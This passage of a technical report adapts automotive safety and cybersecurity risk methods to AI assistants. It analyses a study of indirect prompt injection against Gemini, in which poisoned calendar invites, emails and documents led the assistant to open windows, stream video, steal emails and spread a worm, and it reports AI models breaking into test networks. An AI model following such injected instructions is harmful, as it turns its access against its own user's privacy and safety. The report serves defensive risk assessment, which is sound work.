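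The experts assign these scores themselves, so an overconfident team will report high certainty. The index can also distort priorities. Benyahya and colleagues recommend dealing first with paths that combine high impact, low effort and high objectivity. A company that follows this advice might delay dealing with new attacks on learned models, because their certainty will often be low. A low index is more useful as a reason to run a test.

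TARA 2.0 also changes the feasibility scale. Each factor runs from 0 to 3, so no single step can add 13 points, and the level of driving automation becomes a sixth factor. As a result, falsifying satellite positions can go from medium to high feasibility when the vehicle moves from level 4 to level 5, because no operator can step in. This mixes the attacker's effort with people's ability to limit the harm. Rating them separately would make it clearer which one a new safeguard improves. Like TARA 2.0, a published assessment of Google's Gemini assistants uses six factors, but it averages them.

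### Attackers with AI assistance

The expertise factor rests on the assumption that skilled attackers are scarce, and capable AI models weaken that assumption. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had strong security controls, and its builders had not planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the quickest taking 5 hours and 18 minutes at an estimated cost of $50.

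The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The test also targeted a company network rather than a car or a learned model. The result is still relevant to a TARA when an attack path begins with a break-in at a supplier or data centre, as it might if the attacker wants to poison training data or steal weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

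An AI model can move an attack path from the lowest Annex G rating to the highest by changing only two factors. The first discoverer in the earlier illustration had 30 points, which gives the lowest rating. If a model cuts the work from six months to one and a proficient person can now do it, the sum falls to 14, a medium rating. If a layman can do it in that time, the sum is 11 and the rating is high. These levels are again assumed.

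For shorter attacks, the change in speed hardly affects the score. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, solved a reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds that might take a human expert about 12 hours. Both times are under a day, so both score 0. The main difference is that one person can now run many such tasks at once, without the expertise that scores 6 points.

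Analysts therefore need a rule for where to count AI assistance. A sensible rule is to treat the model as equipment and rate only the expertise that its user still needs. A model that anyone can use for the attack is standard equipment, and one that only selected organisations can run is specialised or harder to obtain. The equipment rating depends on safeguards as well as access, because a public model is less useful to an attacker if its safeguards block the request.

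Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, make that restriction temporary. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes an AI Security Institute analysis that found open models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months. The institute cautioned that the comparison might not predict how soon open models would catch up with the most recent jumps in capability. Open models' safeguards are also easy to bypass because nobody controls access to the models.

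AI assistance has not made every attack easy. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none in the most difficult class. An analyst who sets expertise to 0 for every path would therefore exaggerate how easy some attacks are. It is better to ask whether a current model can perform the particular steps on the path, which the analyst can test.

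### Measuring, separating and dating the ratings

Analysts could measure how often an attack succeeds, rate discovery and reuse separately, or give each rating an expiry date. Each change would address a different weakness of the table but add work.

A measured success rate supplies the information that the five factors leave out, and testing can also measure partial progress. The Annex G table has no place for either. When the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 on an earlier, weaker network, the model completed the whole 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

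Small samples leave the true success rate uncertain, however. If testers try an injection 100 times against an assistant and it never works, the true success rate could still be nearly 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an attacker with another 100 tries would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The result also applies only to the wordings and version tested. A good attacker may find better wordings, so a measured rate is more often a lower limit on what attackers can achieve than an estimate of it.

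Breier and Hou explain that smart card evaluators rate the effort to find an attack and show that it works separately from the effort to repeat it on another device. ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction. With separate ratings, the record for the mail assistant would list 30 for discovery and 0 for reuse, so analysts would not need to argue about which number is correct.

Someone still has to choose which rating determines the risk value. Breier and Hou rate a hardware step by a follower's effort unless evidence shows that an attacker must repeat the difficult work on each unit. They also don't count an implementation's resistance until the required evidence exists. In their example, a key in a security module has 8 points and a risk value of 5 without evidence. With a supplier's evaluation that covers this module and its configuration, it has 27 points and a risk value of 2. The same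 rule would suit a company that sets a targeted attack feasibility (TAF), which is a target for feasibility after controls are in place.

If analysts applied the follower rule strictly to learned models, most known weaknesses would get a high rating, and the ratings would no longer help rank them. Analysts could then rank the attack paths by impact and measured success rate. The discovery rating would still be useful for weaknesses nobody has found yet, because it indicates how long a developer might have before the first attack.

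An expiry date deals with ratings that were correct when analysts made them but may since have become outdated. Breier and Hou reopen a decision after certain events, such as the publication of an attack on a component family used in the item. That trigger misses attacks that stay secret and improvements in attackers' general tools. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, the institute's estimate was eight months.

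A rating that depends on scarce expertise should therefore remain valid for months, not for the life of a car. Four months is a defensible starting point because it is the low end of the range for how far open-weight models lag. Ratings that depend on physical access can remain valid longer, because better software does not give an attacker physical access to the vehicle. Frequent reviews are expensive, so a company with hundreds of attack paths would have to limit them to paths whose risk value would change if the time or expertise points fell.

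A single entry for the mail assistant can include all three remedies. It could record a discovery rating of 30 and a reuse rating of 0, with 4 successes in 400 attempts against a named version of the assistant. The true success rate for those wordings would probably lie between 0.3 and 2.5 percent. The entry would expire after four months, or earlier if the developer changed the model or somebody published a better attack.

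## Risk value and residual risk: the Gemini assistants as a worked case

Analysts calculate a risk value for the system as it stands, then recalculate it with protective measures in place to get the residual risk. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need*, calculated both for Google's Gemini assistants, using a TARA adapted from ISO/SAE 21434. They also attacked the real products, so readers can compare their ratings with the results of the attacks.

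### Assets, attackers and threats

The study covers the Gemini web application, the mobile application and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. Nassi and colleagues take the position of a private user who reads email, arranges meetings and controls household appliances through the assistant. They identify four groups of assets:

- personal data, such as emails, photos, contacts and calendar entries
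- applications that the assistant can control, such as a web browser
- the user's "mode and mood", meaning live pictures or sound of the user, the user's location and the user's state of mind
- devices, including the phone and any connected appliances

The study's list, like AgentHeLLM's, contains what an attack could harm, not components of the assistant such as its memory or its permissions. The components appear in the study's attack paths instead.

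The attacker can be anyone who knows the user's email address and can share something with the user. Nassi and colleagues mention a burglar, a marketer, a spouse or boss who wants to know where the user is, a colleague looking for information, and an obsessive fan who wants video of a celebrity. They assume the attacker has ordinary computing skills and no expertise in attacking machine learning. Every attack is an indirect prompt injection. The attacker sends an email, calendar invitation or document containing instructions, and the assistant follows them after the user asks about emails, meetings or files.

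Nassi and colleagues sort the threats into five classes:

- Short-term context poisoning changes the assistant's behaviour during one conversation.
- Long-term memory poisoning changes what the assistant remembers, so it also affects later conversations.
- Tool misuse turns the tool that read the shared content against the user, for example by making the calendar tool delete a meeting.
- Automatic agent invocation reaches another part of the assistant, for example from the calendar to the home appliances.
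- Automatic app invocation opens other applications on an Android phone, which may have permissions that the assistant lacks.

Short-term context poisoning is also the first step in the other four, so the classes describe how far an attack gets more than separate kinds of attack. The 14 scenarios are easier to compare by their results:

| Class | Scenario | Impact | Risk | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
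| Short-term context poisoning | Abusive speech | Moderate | High | Low |
| Short-term context poisoning | Spam | Minor | Medium | Very low |
| Short-term context poisoning | Phishing | Critical | Very high | Medium |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation | Negligible | Low | Very low |
| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding calendar events | Minor | Medium | Very low |
| Automatic agent invocation | Opening windows | Critical | Critical | Medium |
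| Automatic agent invocation | Switching on the boiler | Moderate | High | Low |
| Automatic agent invocation | Switching lights on or off | Moderate | High | Low |
| Automatic app invocation | Downloading a file to the phone | Minor | Medium | Very low |
| Automatic app invocation | Locating the user | Moderate | High | Low |
| Automatic app invocation | Streaming live video of the user | Critical | Critical | Medium |
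| Automatic app invocation | Stealing details of meetings | Severe | Very high | Medium |
| Automatic app invocation | Stealing emails | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Automatic app invocation | A worm that spreads by email | Critical | Critical | Medium |

The evidence behind the rows varies. For disinformation, Nassi and colleagues rely on an earlier demonstration by Johann Rehberger. They describe the worm as something an attacker could build on top of the email theft. The email theft sent out subject lines, but its critical rating is for the loss of whole emails. The study rates the impact of disinformation as minor in the text, which would make the risk medium, but as negligible in the summary table.

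### From six factors to a critical risk

The impact scale has five levels, one more than in ISO/SAE 21434, and keeps the standard's four categories:

| Impact | Financial loss | Operation | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Under $100 | Easily reversed | Slight effect on mental health | Loss of non-sensitive data |
| Moderate | Under $1,000 | Reversed with some effort | Significant effect on mental health, or a negligible effect on the user's surroundings | Approximate location |
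| Severe | Under $10,000 | Reversed with significant effort | Effect on the surroundings that could lead to something worse, such as a burglary | Loss of important data, such as meetings |
| Critical | Over $10,000 | Loss of a capability, such as access to an account | Danger to life | Loss of sensitive data, such as emails or live video |

A scenario's impact is the highest of its four ratings. For the likelihood, Nassi and colleagues score six factors from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack:

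| Factor | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Laptop or phone | Graphics processor or server | Cluster of graphics processors | Tools restricted to threat actors |
| Expertise | Layman | Bachelor's-level computing skills | Doctoral-level AI skills | Several such experts |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | Frequent | About once a month | About once a year |
| Knowledge | Public information | User's email address | User's password | How the assistant is implemented |
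| Preparation time | Under a day | Under a week | Under a month | Under a year |
| User interaction | None | Routine request | Unusual request | Extensive help from the user |

The average of the six scores determines the likelihood. An average of 2.4 or more counts as very likely, 1.8 to 2.4 as likely, 1.2 to 1.8 as moderately likely, 0.6 to 1.2 as unlikely, and anything lower as very unlikely. A matrix then gives the risk:

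| Likelihood | Negligible | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

To open a window in the user's home, the attacker needs a laptop (3), bachelor's-level skills (2), no particular moment (3), the user's email address (2), less than a day of preparation (3) and a routine request from the user (2). The average is

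(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 15 / 6 = 2.5,

so the attack is very likely. With a critical impact, the risk is critical. Nassi and colleagues use the same six scores for every scenario except phishing, where the victim has to type in personal details. That lowers the last factor to 0 and the average to 2.17, which is likely.

If any factor in the window result were one point lower, the average would be 2.33 and the risk would fall to very high. A disagreement over calendar settings could justify that reduction. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) reports that Andy Wen, a security product manager at Google, said the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add invitations to a calendar. The researchers replied that some of the attacks had arrived through an email subject or a document title instead. That reply addresses the objection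 for the email theft, but the window demonstration used the calendar. If a stranger's invitation doesn't appear there by default, a burglar would first have to become a known contact, which a spouse or colleague already is.

The critical rating comes from the privacy impact, because somebody outside could photograph the user at home. The study rates the possibility that a burglar climbs in as a severe safety impact, which gives a very high risk. According to Wired, the "windows" in the demonstration were smart shutters that rolled up. An open shutter exposes the residents to view but leaves the glass between a burglar and the room. The critical rating therefore still holds, but the safety rating looks too high for the device that the researchers controlled.

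A company that kept the four categories separate would record a critical privacy risk, a very high safety risk, a medium operational risk and a low financial risk. It could then treat the privacy risk with a curtain and the burglary risk with a lock.

### Ten threats out of 14

Nassi and colleagues report that 73 percent of the threats pose a high to critical risk. They list four critical threats, two very high, four high, three medium and one low, so 10 of 14, or 71 percent, are high or above. The figures probably differ because their summary table has two entries for video streaming, one for the calendar and one for email. Counting both gives 11 of 15, or 73 percent. Expert Insights' *Google’s Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites* also counts 15 exploits in the researchers' conference presentation.

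The difference of two percentage points matters less than the choice of scenarios. The researchers counted opening a window, switching on a boiler and switching on the lights as three scenarios because they had three kinds of appliance. If they had grouped these as "controlling the home" and given the group the highest of the three ratings, the result would be 8 of 12, or 67 percent. Because the percentage depends on how analysts divide the threats into scenarios, a company shouldn't use it to compare two products whose analysts divided them differently.

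The ratings also describe harm to a single user. A worm that steals the emails of everyone it reaches gets the same risk value as the theft of one person's emails, because both have a critical privacy impact. Nassi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can send the same invitation to more people with negligible extra effort. Their scales don't include the number of victims, so anyone who wants to rank the worm above a single theft has to record that number separately.

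### What changed from the automotive standard

Nassi and colleagues average the factor scores, while the attack-potential method in ISO/SAE 21434 adds them. This changes little in itself, because an average of six scores is their sum divided by six. The larger difference is in the weights. Each step on the study's scale is worth one point, whereas an increase in attack time from one month to six adds 13 points on the ISO scale. From a total of 15 points, no single obstacle can make an attack less than "likely" on the study's scale. If only the manufacturer's own engineers knew enough to carry out the attack, the knowledge score would fall from 2 to 0 and the average to 2.17. The matrix would still give a very high risk for the window, even though hardly anyone could open it that way.

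The sixth factor, user interaction, is not part of the attack-potential method, but the standard's CVSS-based method includes it, as Breier and Hou describe. It is a sensible addition for an assistant, because an attack that works when somebody asks about today's meetings will succeed on most days, while one that needs the victim to enter a card number will often fail.

Nassi and colleagues call the combined result "likelihood", although five of the six factors measure the attacker's effort and the other measures the victim's cooperation. None measures how many people want to attack. Their "very likely" rating therefore describes how easy an attack is, and it can be correct even if real prompt injection attacks are "exceedingly rare", as Wen says in the Wired article.

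The change to the safety category affects the results most. Nassi and colleagues add effects on mental health to the standard's injury classes, so abusive speech from the assistant has the same moderate safety impact as a boiler that switches itself on. They also count physical effects on the home that injure nobody.

If an analyst returned to the narrower definition and found that no scenario causes physical injury, abusive speech would have a negligible impact in all four categories, and its risk would fall from high to low. The boiler and the lights would keep their minor financial and operational impacts, and their risk would fall from high to medium. Only 7 of the 14 threats would remain high or above.

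That result would be hard to defend for a product that talks to people all day, because an assistant that tells a depressed user to die can do serious harm. Abouelnaga and Jakobs note that the standard allows additional impact categories with a suitable justification, so a company can include this harm without redefining safety. A separate category for mental harm would show that abusive speech and the boiler are rated high for different reasons.

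### The window after protective measures

Nassi and colleagues then recalculate the risk for a combination of five protective measures:

- Context isolation keeps what one part of the assistant has read away from the other parts.
- Input and output validation uses fixed rules, without machine learning, to detect suspicious text.
- A/B testing compares what the assistant would do with and without the outside content, and asks the user if the results differ.
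- Control flow integrity requires the user's confirmation for actions that involve outside content.
- Chaining prevention stops the assistant from carrying out a series of actions in response to one request, unless the user confirms them.

They assume that an attacker would need a cluster of graphics processors (1), doctoral-level AI skills (1), detailed knowledge of the defences (0) and several months of preparation (0). The window of opportunity (3) and the routine request (2) stay the same. The average is

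(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 7 / 6 ≈ 1.17,

which is unlikely. The risk of opening the window falls from critical to medium.

This result is also close to a boundary, but just below it. One more point would raise the average to 1.33, making the attack moderately likely and the risk high. If the attack took three weeks to prepare instead of several months, that would be enough to add the point.

The ISO point scale gives a similar result. Before the measures, the window attack scores 3 for requiring a proficient attacker and 0 for every other factor. Knowledge of the product counts as public, since an email address is information about the victim. The total of 3 means high feasibility. If a critical impact on the study's scale corresponds to "severe" in the standard, the example matrix that Marques and colleagues reproduce gives a risk value of 5. After the measures, the attack scores 17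 for elapsed time (several months), 6 for expertise (expert), 7 for knowledge (confidential), 0 for window of opportunity and 4 for equipment (specialised). The total of 34 means very low feasibility and a risk value of 2.

Both scales therefore show a large reduction from the measures, but they differ when an assumption fails, for example if somebody leaks the details of the defences and nothing else changes. On the study's scale, the attacker again needs only an email address, so the knowledge score rises to 2 and the average to 1.5, which makes the risk high. On the ISO scale, the sum falls from 34 to 27, but the 17 points for time keep feasibility very low, so the risk value stays at 2.

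### A residual rating that nobody measured

Nassi and colleagues demonstrated attacks on the unprotected assistants, but they did not build the five measures and try to defeat them. The six scores after the measures therefore describe an imagined attack. Demonstrations support the first risk rating but not the residual one, even though both use the same units.

The ratings for the five threat classes depend little on which measures apply. All five measures apply to automatic agent and app invocation, while only chaining prevention applies to tool misuse. Yet every class receives the same six scores (1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2), as though one measure were as hard to defeat as five.

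The assumed attacker's resources also wouldn't help equally against every measure. A cluster of graphics processors might help the attacker find wording that slips past a filter, but it is of little use against a confirmation button that conventional code displays, because the attacker then has to mislead the user. Needing to mislead the user would affect the user-interaction factor, which Nassi and colleagues leave at 2.

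The most serious problem is that the assumed effort applies only to the first attacker. Once somebody publishes a way past the defences, a follower needs a laptop, ordinary skills, an email address and less than a day, and the scores return to 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2:

| Situation | Average of six factors | Risk in the study's matrix | ISO points | ISO risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protective measures | 2.5 | Critical | 3 | 5 |
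| Measures in place, nobody knows a bypass | 1.17 | Medium | 34 | 2 |
| Details of the defences leak | 1.5 | High | 27 | 2 |
| Somebody publishes a working bypass | 2.5 | Critical | 3 | 5 |

In research from 2025 and 2026, attackers who adapted to such defences usually did better against them and sometimes got past them. The evidence comes from Google DeepMind's own tests, which SecurityWeek describes, and from a later attack on Gemini, which The Hacker News (2026) reports. Google has since fixed the flaw behind that attack.

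A medium residual risk is therefore better understood as medium only while nobody has a working bypass, and critical once somebody does. A company that retains the risk on this basis could record a cybersecurity claim that defeating the defences takes months of expert work, though a single published bypass would refute that claim.

Some measures would still work after the publication. Suppose the bypass defeats the filters, but the assistant cannot open a window until the user presses a button outside the conversation. The attacker then needs extensive help from the user, which lowers the user-interaction score to 0. The average is 13 / 6 = 2.17, and the risk is very high. On the ISO point scale, the confirmation changes nothing, because none of the five factors covers the user. Both results understate the protection a well-designed button provides. A company could test the button directly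 by sending false requests to volunteers and counting how many they approve. If they approve 2 of 200, the button stops 99 percent of the attempts that reach it, which is more useful to know than a change of one level in a matrix.

### Google's response

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop protective measures, and the two sides met on 6 March. In a statement dated 26 June and included in the study, Google thanked the researchers and said their work had accelerated measures it had already begun. Google called the demonstrated scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video. Wen told Wired that malicious hackers had not exploited the weaknesses.

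Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five measures:

- Machine-learning classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files, and filter them out.
- Additional instructions around the content remind the model to do what the user asked and ignore anything else.
- The software refuses to display images from outside addresses and removes suspicious links.
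- Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.
- Notifications tell users when Gemini has blocked something.

Google also trained the Gemini 2.5 models on examples of attacks. To counter the attacks in the study, Google says it now asks for confirmation more widely, including for controlling devices, and has improved its classifiers and its detection of unsafe links. It also says that it reran the original attacks with many variations, and that it had deployed the measures to all users before the study appeared.

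Google's measures mostly differ from the five that Nassi and colleagues rated. User confirmation appears in both lists, but A/B testing and context isolation appear only in the study, and the classifiers only in Google's account. The medium residual risk rating therefore applies to the researchers' proposal, not to Gemini as Google changed it.

Google's measures also differ in how they can fail. A classifier estimates whether a text is malicious, and an attacker can keep rewording the text until the estimate is wrong. A rule that requires users to confirm every request to open a window doesn't depend on the wording. But it protects only the actions on its list, and users who see many confirmation prompts may stop reading them.

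*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google has since kept the defences up to date. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated tests, outside researchers and public reports. It then generates variants of each attack, uses some to retrain the defences and keeps others for testing. Engineers can change fixed rules, such as those on confirmations and chains of tool calls, more quickly because they only need to edit a configuration. To find out what a defence contributes, Google simulates attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs with the defence switched on and then off.

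The study lacks that last test, which could replace the assumed processors and months of work with a success rate before and after each measure. Gavish reports a reduction in successful attacks but gives no rates, so outsiders can't calculate a residual risk, and Google could calculate one only for the attacks it had tested.

Google and its critics agree that indirect prompt injection will remain a problem. Gavish writes that it is not something "you 'solve' and move on" from. Commenting on the study in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, the security specialist Schneier (2025) writes that language models cannot separate trusted commands from untrusted data, and that nobody can block these attacks as a class. If Schneier is right, no set of filters will justify a permanently low feasibility rating. A company can still reduce the impact of an attack, for example by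 not connecting the assistant to smart-home windows.

Google appears to have done some of this from the start. According to help text quoted by Willison, the Google Home extension, which lets Gemini control appliances, can operate window coverings, lights and climate control but excludes some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors. The text also warns users not to rely on Gemini for requests that could injure somebody if they "fail to start or stop". That warning isn't about attackers, and the study's TARA has no entry for the risk it describes.

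### A HARA for the window and the boiler

A HARA would start from the same appliances and identify how they could hurt somebody if the assistant made a mistake, such as mishearing a request, choosing the wrong window or acting on an old instruction. The item is the function "control the home by voice or text". It includes the phone's microphone as sensor, the assistant and its home-control software as controller, and the motor or boiler as actuator.

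The automotive exposure catalogues describe roads, so this analysis needs new exposure classes. In the ratings below, E2 means less than 1 percent of the time, E3 means 1 to 10 percent, and E4 means more than 10 percent. The window is a motorized window, not a shutter. All the ratings are assumptions made for this example, and the ASILs are included only for comparison, since ISO 26262 applies to road vehicles.

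| Malfunction | Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window opens without a request | Nobody at home | S0 | E4 | C3 | QM |
| Window opens without a request | Small child alone in an upstairs room | S3 | E2 | C3 | ASIL B |
| Window closes without a request | Somebody's hand in the frame | S2 | E2 | C2 | QM |
| Boiler starts without a request | Thermostat limits the temperature | S0 | E4 | C3 | QM |
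| Boiler overheats the water | Somebody steps into the shower, no thermostat counted | S2 | E3 | C2 | ASIL A |
| Boiler stays off despite a request | Freezing weather, frail resident who can reach the wall switch | S3 | E2 | C1 | QM |

The burglary in the TARA took place in an empty home, but in the HARA an empty home rates S0 because the malfunction injures nobody. The dangerous case is a child falling from an upstairs window, which Nassi and colleagues don't consider. Its three ratings add up to 8, which gives ASIL B.

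This finding also changes the TARA, because an attacker who opens the window could cause the same fall. The analysts should add this as a damage scenario. On the study's scale, its safety impact is critical because it endangers life, while the burglary was only severe. After the protective measures, both risks are medium, since the matrix gives the same result for severe and critical impacts when an attack is unlikely. A company that looked only at the residual risk would miss the difference in severity between a stolen television and a child's death.

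The fall also shows the limits of two remedies in the study. Nassi and colleagues recommend telling users what the assistant has done and giving them a button to reverse it. This helps if a burglar is still on the way, but the notification comes too late to prevent the child's fall. Asking for confirmation before the action is better, but a parent approving the request from the office may not know that the child is in the room.

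A mechanical stop that prevents the window from opening more than a few centimetres works whether the assistant misheard a request or followed an attacker's instructions, and a published bypass of the filters doesn't weaken it. The HARA gives a reason to install one, but the TARA's privacy rating would not, because somebody can take photographs through a window that is closed or open a few centimetres.

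The boiler's rating depends on the boundary of the item. If the boiler belongs to the item, its thermostat is an internal safety mechanism and doesn't count in the rating, so overheated water is rated ASIL A. If the item ends at the command to the boiler, an independent thermostat can count as outside protection, and an unwanted start only wastes energy. The analysts then have to check that the thermostat is independent, because if the assistant can also raise the temperature limit, a single mistake or attack could both start the boiler and remove the protection against overheating.

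The last row of the table concerns a command that has no effect. None of the study's 14 scenarios covers an appliance that fails to respond, because the study was about what an attacker could make the assistant do. The rating is QM only while the resident can reach the wall switch. For somebody who cannot get out of bed and controls the heating by voice, the controllability class rises from C1 to C3 and the rating becomes ASIL B.

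That resident may need the assistant more than anyone else, yet Google's help text tells such a person not to rely on it. A carmaker can rate controllability for an average driver who has passed a test, but the developer of a home assistant doesn't know whether the user is an engineer, a toddler or a patient. The developer would have to rate controllability for the least able person who can be expected to depend on the function, or ask who lives in the home before connecting the boiler.

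## Integrity and assurance levels: what evidence a learned model can supply

The ratings from a HARA or a TARA determine how rigorously engineers must develop a function. An emergency braking function rated ASIL D requires more tests, more documents and stricter reviews than a rear light rated ASIL A. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* states the underlying principle that if developers build software with adequate rigour, the residual risk from software failures falls to an acceptable level. Under ISO 26262, an assessor checks whether the developers used suitable methods and, if they did, infers that few dangerous errors remain. The standard doesn't require developers to measure how often the software fails. The assessor's inference is based on experience with code that people wrote, and it may not hold for trained weights.

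### How an ASIL selects development methods

Part 6 of ISO 26262, on software, contains tables of methods. For each method and each ASIL, they show whether the standard highly recommends the method (++), recommends it (+) or makes no recommendation (o). *An Analysis of ISO 26262* reproduces the table on handling errors in the software architecture from the 2011 edition:

| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
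|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

Graceful degradation means giving up less important functions to protect safety. Independent parallel redundancy can mean that two different programs do the same job side by side. Developers can ignore such redundancy at ASIL B but need a good reason to leave it out at ASIL D.

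### CAL and TAF

An annex to ISO/SAE 21434 contains a counterpart to the ASIL, the cybersecurity assurance level (CAL). *Implementation of Automotive Cybersecurity Assurance Level* (2026) describes it as a value from 1 to 4 that companies determine in the concept phase. In *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, Wooderson (2025) says engineers derive it from the impact of the threat scenarios and the attack vector. They assign it to a cybersecurity goal, and the requirements under that goal inherit it. If a control unit must meet several requirements, its developers work to the highest CAL among them.

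The CAL deliberately leaves out most of the components of attack feasibility. *Overview of PAS 8475* (Lightman, 2025) explains that the CAL should depend on stable factors because risk can change over time. This suits learned models, since publishing an attack makes it more feasible but does not change its impact or attack vector, so the developers still have to do the same amount of work. The CAL is less certain when the attack vector is unclear, as with a sticker on a road sign.

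The joint working group of ISO and SAE has been developing the CAL further in a separate document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, since November 2022. In December 2025, *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) gave the first quarter of 2026 as the expected publication date, but the document was not published by then. DIN lists the July 2026 edition as a draft, so its contents may still change.

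The version Lightman presented has three levels instead of four: basic, intermediate and advanced. A higher level can require more security activities, greater depth and formality in carrying them out, and greater independence for the people who check the work. In Wooderson's examples, testers broaden their testing by using more kinds of test, such as penetration testing, in which they attack the system, and fuzz testing, in which a program feeds it masses of unusual input. They deepen the testing by deriving test cases more systematically, for example by sorting inputs into equivalence classes, which are groups that the software should treat alike.

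Testers can use penetration and fuzz testing on an assistant much as they would on a navigation unit. Equivalence classes work badly for a learned model, because passing a test on one image is weak evidence that the model will pass on similar images.

Rules on assessor independence apply to learned models without change, since they concern people. For ASIL C, ISO 26262 requires an assessor who doesn't report to the same direct superior as the developers. For ASIL D, the assessor must be independent of the developers' department in management, resources and release authority. Wooderson proposes the same two rules for CAL 2 and CAL 3 of the new scale.

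PAS 8475 also introduces the targeted attack feasibility (TAF), the feasibility rating that a customer expects once protective measures are in place. The TAF concerns how strong the result must be, whereas the CAL concerns how thoroughly developers work. In Lightman's example, a carmaker buys a component that will sit behind a secure gateway. The carmaker gives the supplier a TAF of 1 for the communication path, meaning the measures must reduce the feasibility of a given attack path to medium. It can do this without revealing the architecture of the whole item. The TAF will probably appear only in an informative annex, so companies would be free to ignore it.

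Agreeing on a TAF for a learned model's own resistance to attack is risky. The supplier could meet the target at delivery and miss it a month later because somebody has published a bypass for the assistant's filters, even though the product hasn't changed. A TAF for the conventional code that limits the assistant's payments is easier to keep.

### Code review, coverage and tracing for weights

Researchers began checking the methods in Part 6 against machine learning in 2017, using the 2011 edition. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki examined 75 software techniques, 34 of which apply to individual software units. They sorted these 34 into those that work for a learned component as they are, those that need adapting, and those that make no sense for it, such as the rule against using a variable name twice.

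Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, cite this analysis as finding that 70 percent of the highly recommended unit-level techniques can be used directly or after adaptation. The original paper reports that about 40 percent of techniques don't apply, regardless of how strongly they are recommended, which leaves about 60 percent. Both figures are less reassuring than they sound, because most of the highly recommended techniques that carry over belong to the lower ASILs. Radlak and colleagues also point out that the analysis doesn't cover how well the techniques find the new kinds of failure. For example, a test of memory use works unchanged on a neural network, but it won't reveal that the network fails to detect skateboarders.

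A year later, Salay and Czarnecki calculated how many methods remain when either there is no specification or people cannot interpret the component. They counted highly recommended methods twice and averaged over the four ASILs. Verification here means checking the design and code, for example by reading or analysing them, and testing means running the software.

| Condition | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
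|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, but nobody can interpret the component | 26% | 97% |

Some assurance methods cannot be used on a pedestrian detector because its specification is only partial, and others because the detector is hard to interpret.

In a code review, engineers can look for mistakes in the code that runs the network and in the training script, but they would learn nothing from reading millions of weights. If a model is easy to interpret, reviewers can find faults in it even without a specification, because anyone can recognise bad reasoning about pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki therefore want developers to choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, and to justify using machine learning at all.

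Coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, such as the share of its statements or branches. A typical image network performs the same calculations on every image, so a single photograph can execute nearly every statement. Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, the share of the network's units that at least one test image activates. This can reveal units that no test has activated, but a test set might activate every unit without including any skateboarders.

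Requirements tracing for a learned model has to bypass the weights. Engineers can link "detect people on skateboards" to a requirement for the training data, then to the images that meet it, and finally to test results on similar images. An assessor can then see what the developers did about skateboarders, but not where in the network the behaviour comes from.

A failed test also means something different for a network than for conventional software, where developers can eliminate every error on a known input. Part 6 treats each failed test as serious at every ASIL, but a network almost always fails some tests. Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers analyse why each test passed or failed, since a detector might pass by recognising the stripes of a pedestrian crossing instead of the person on it.

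### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for instead

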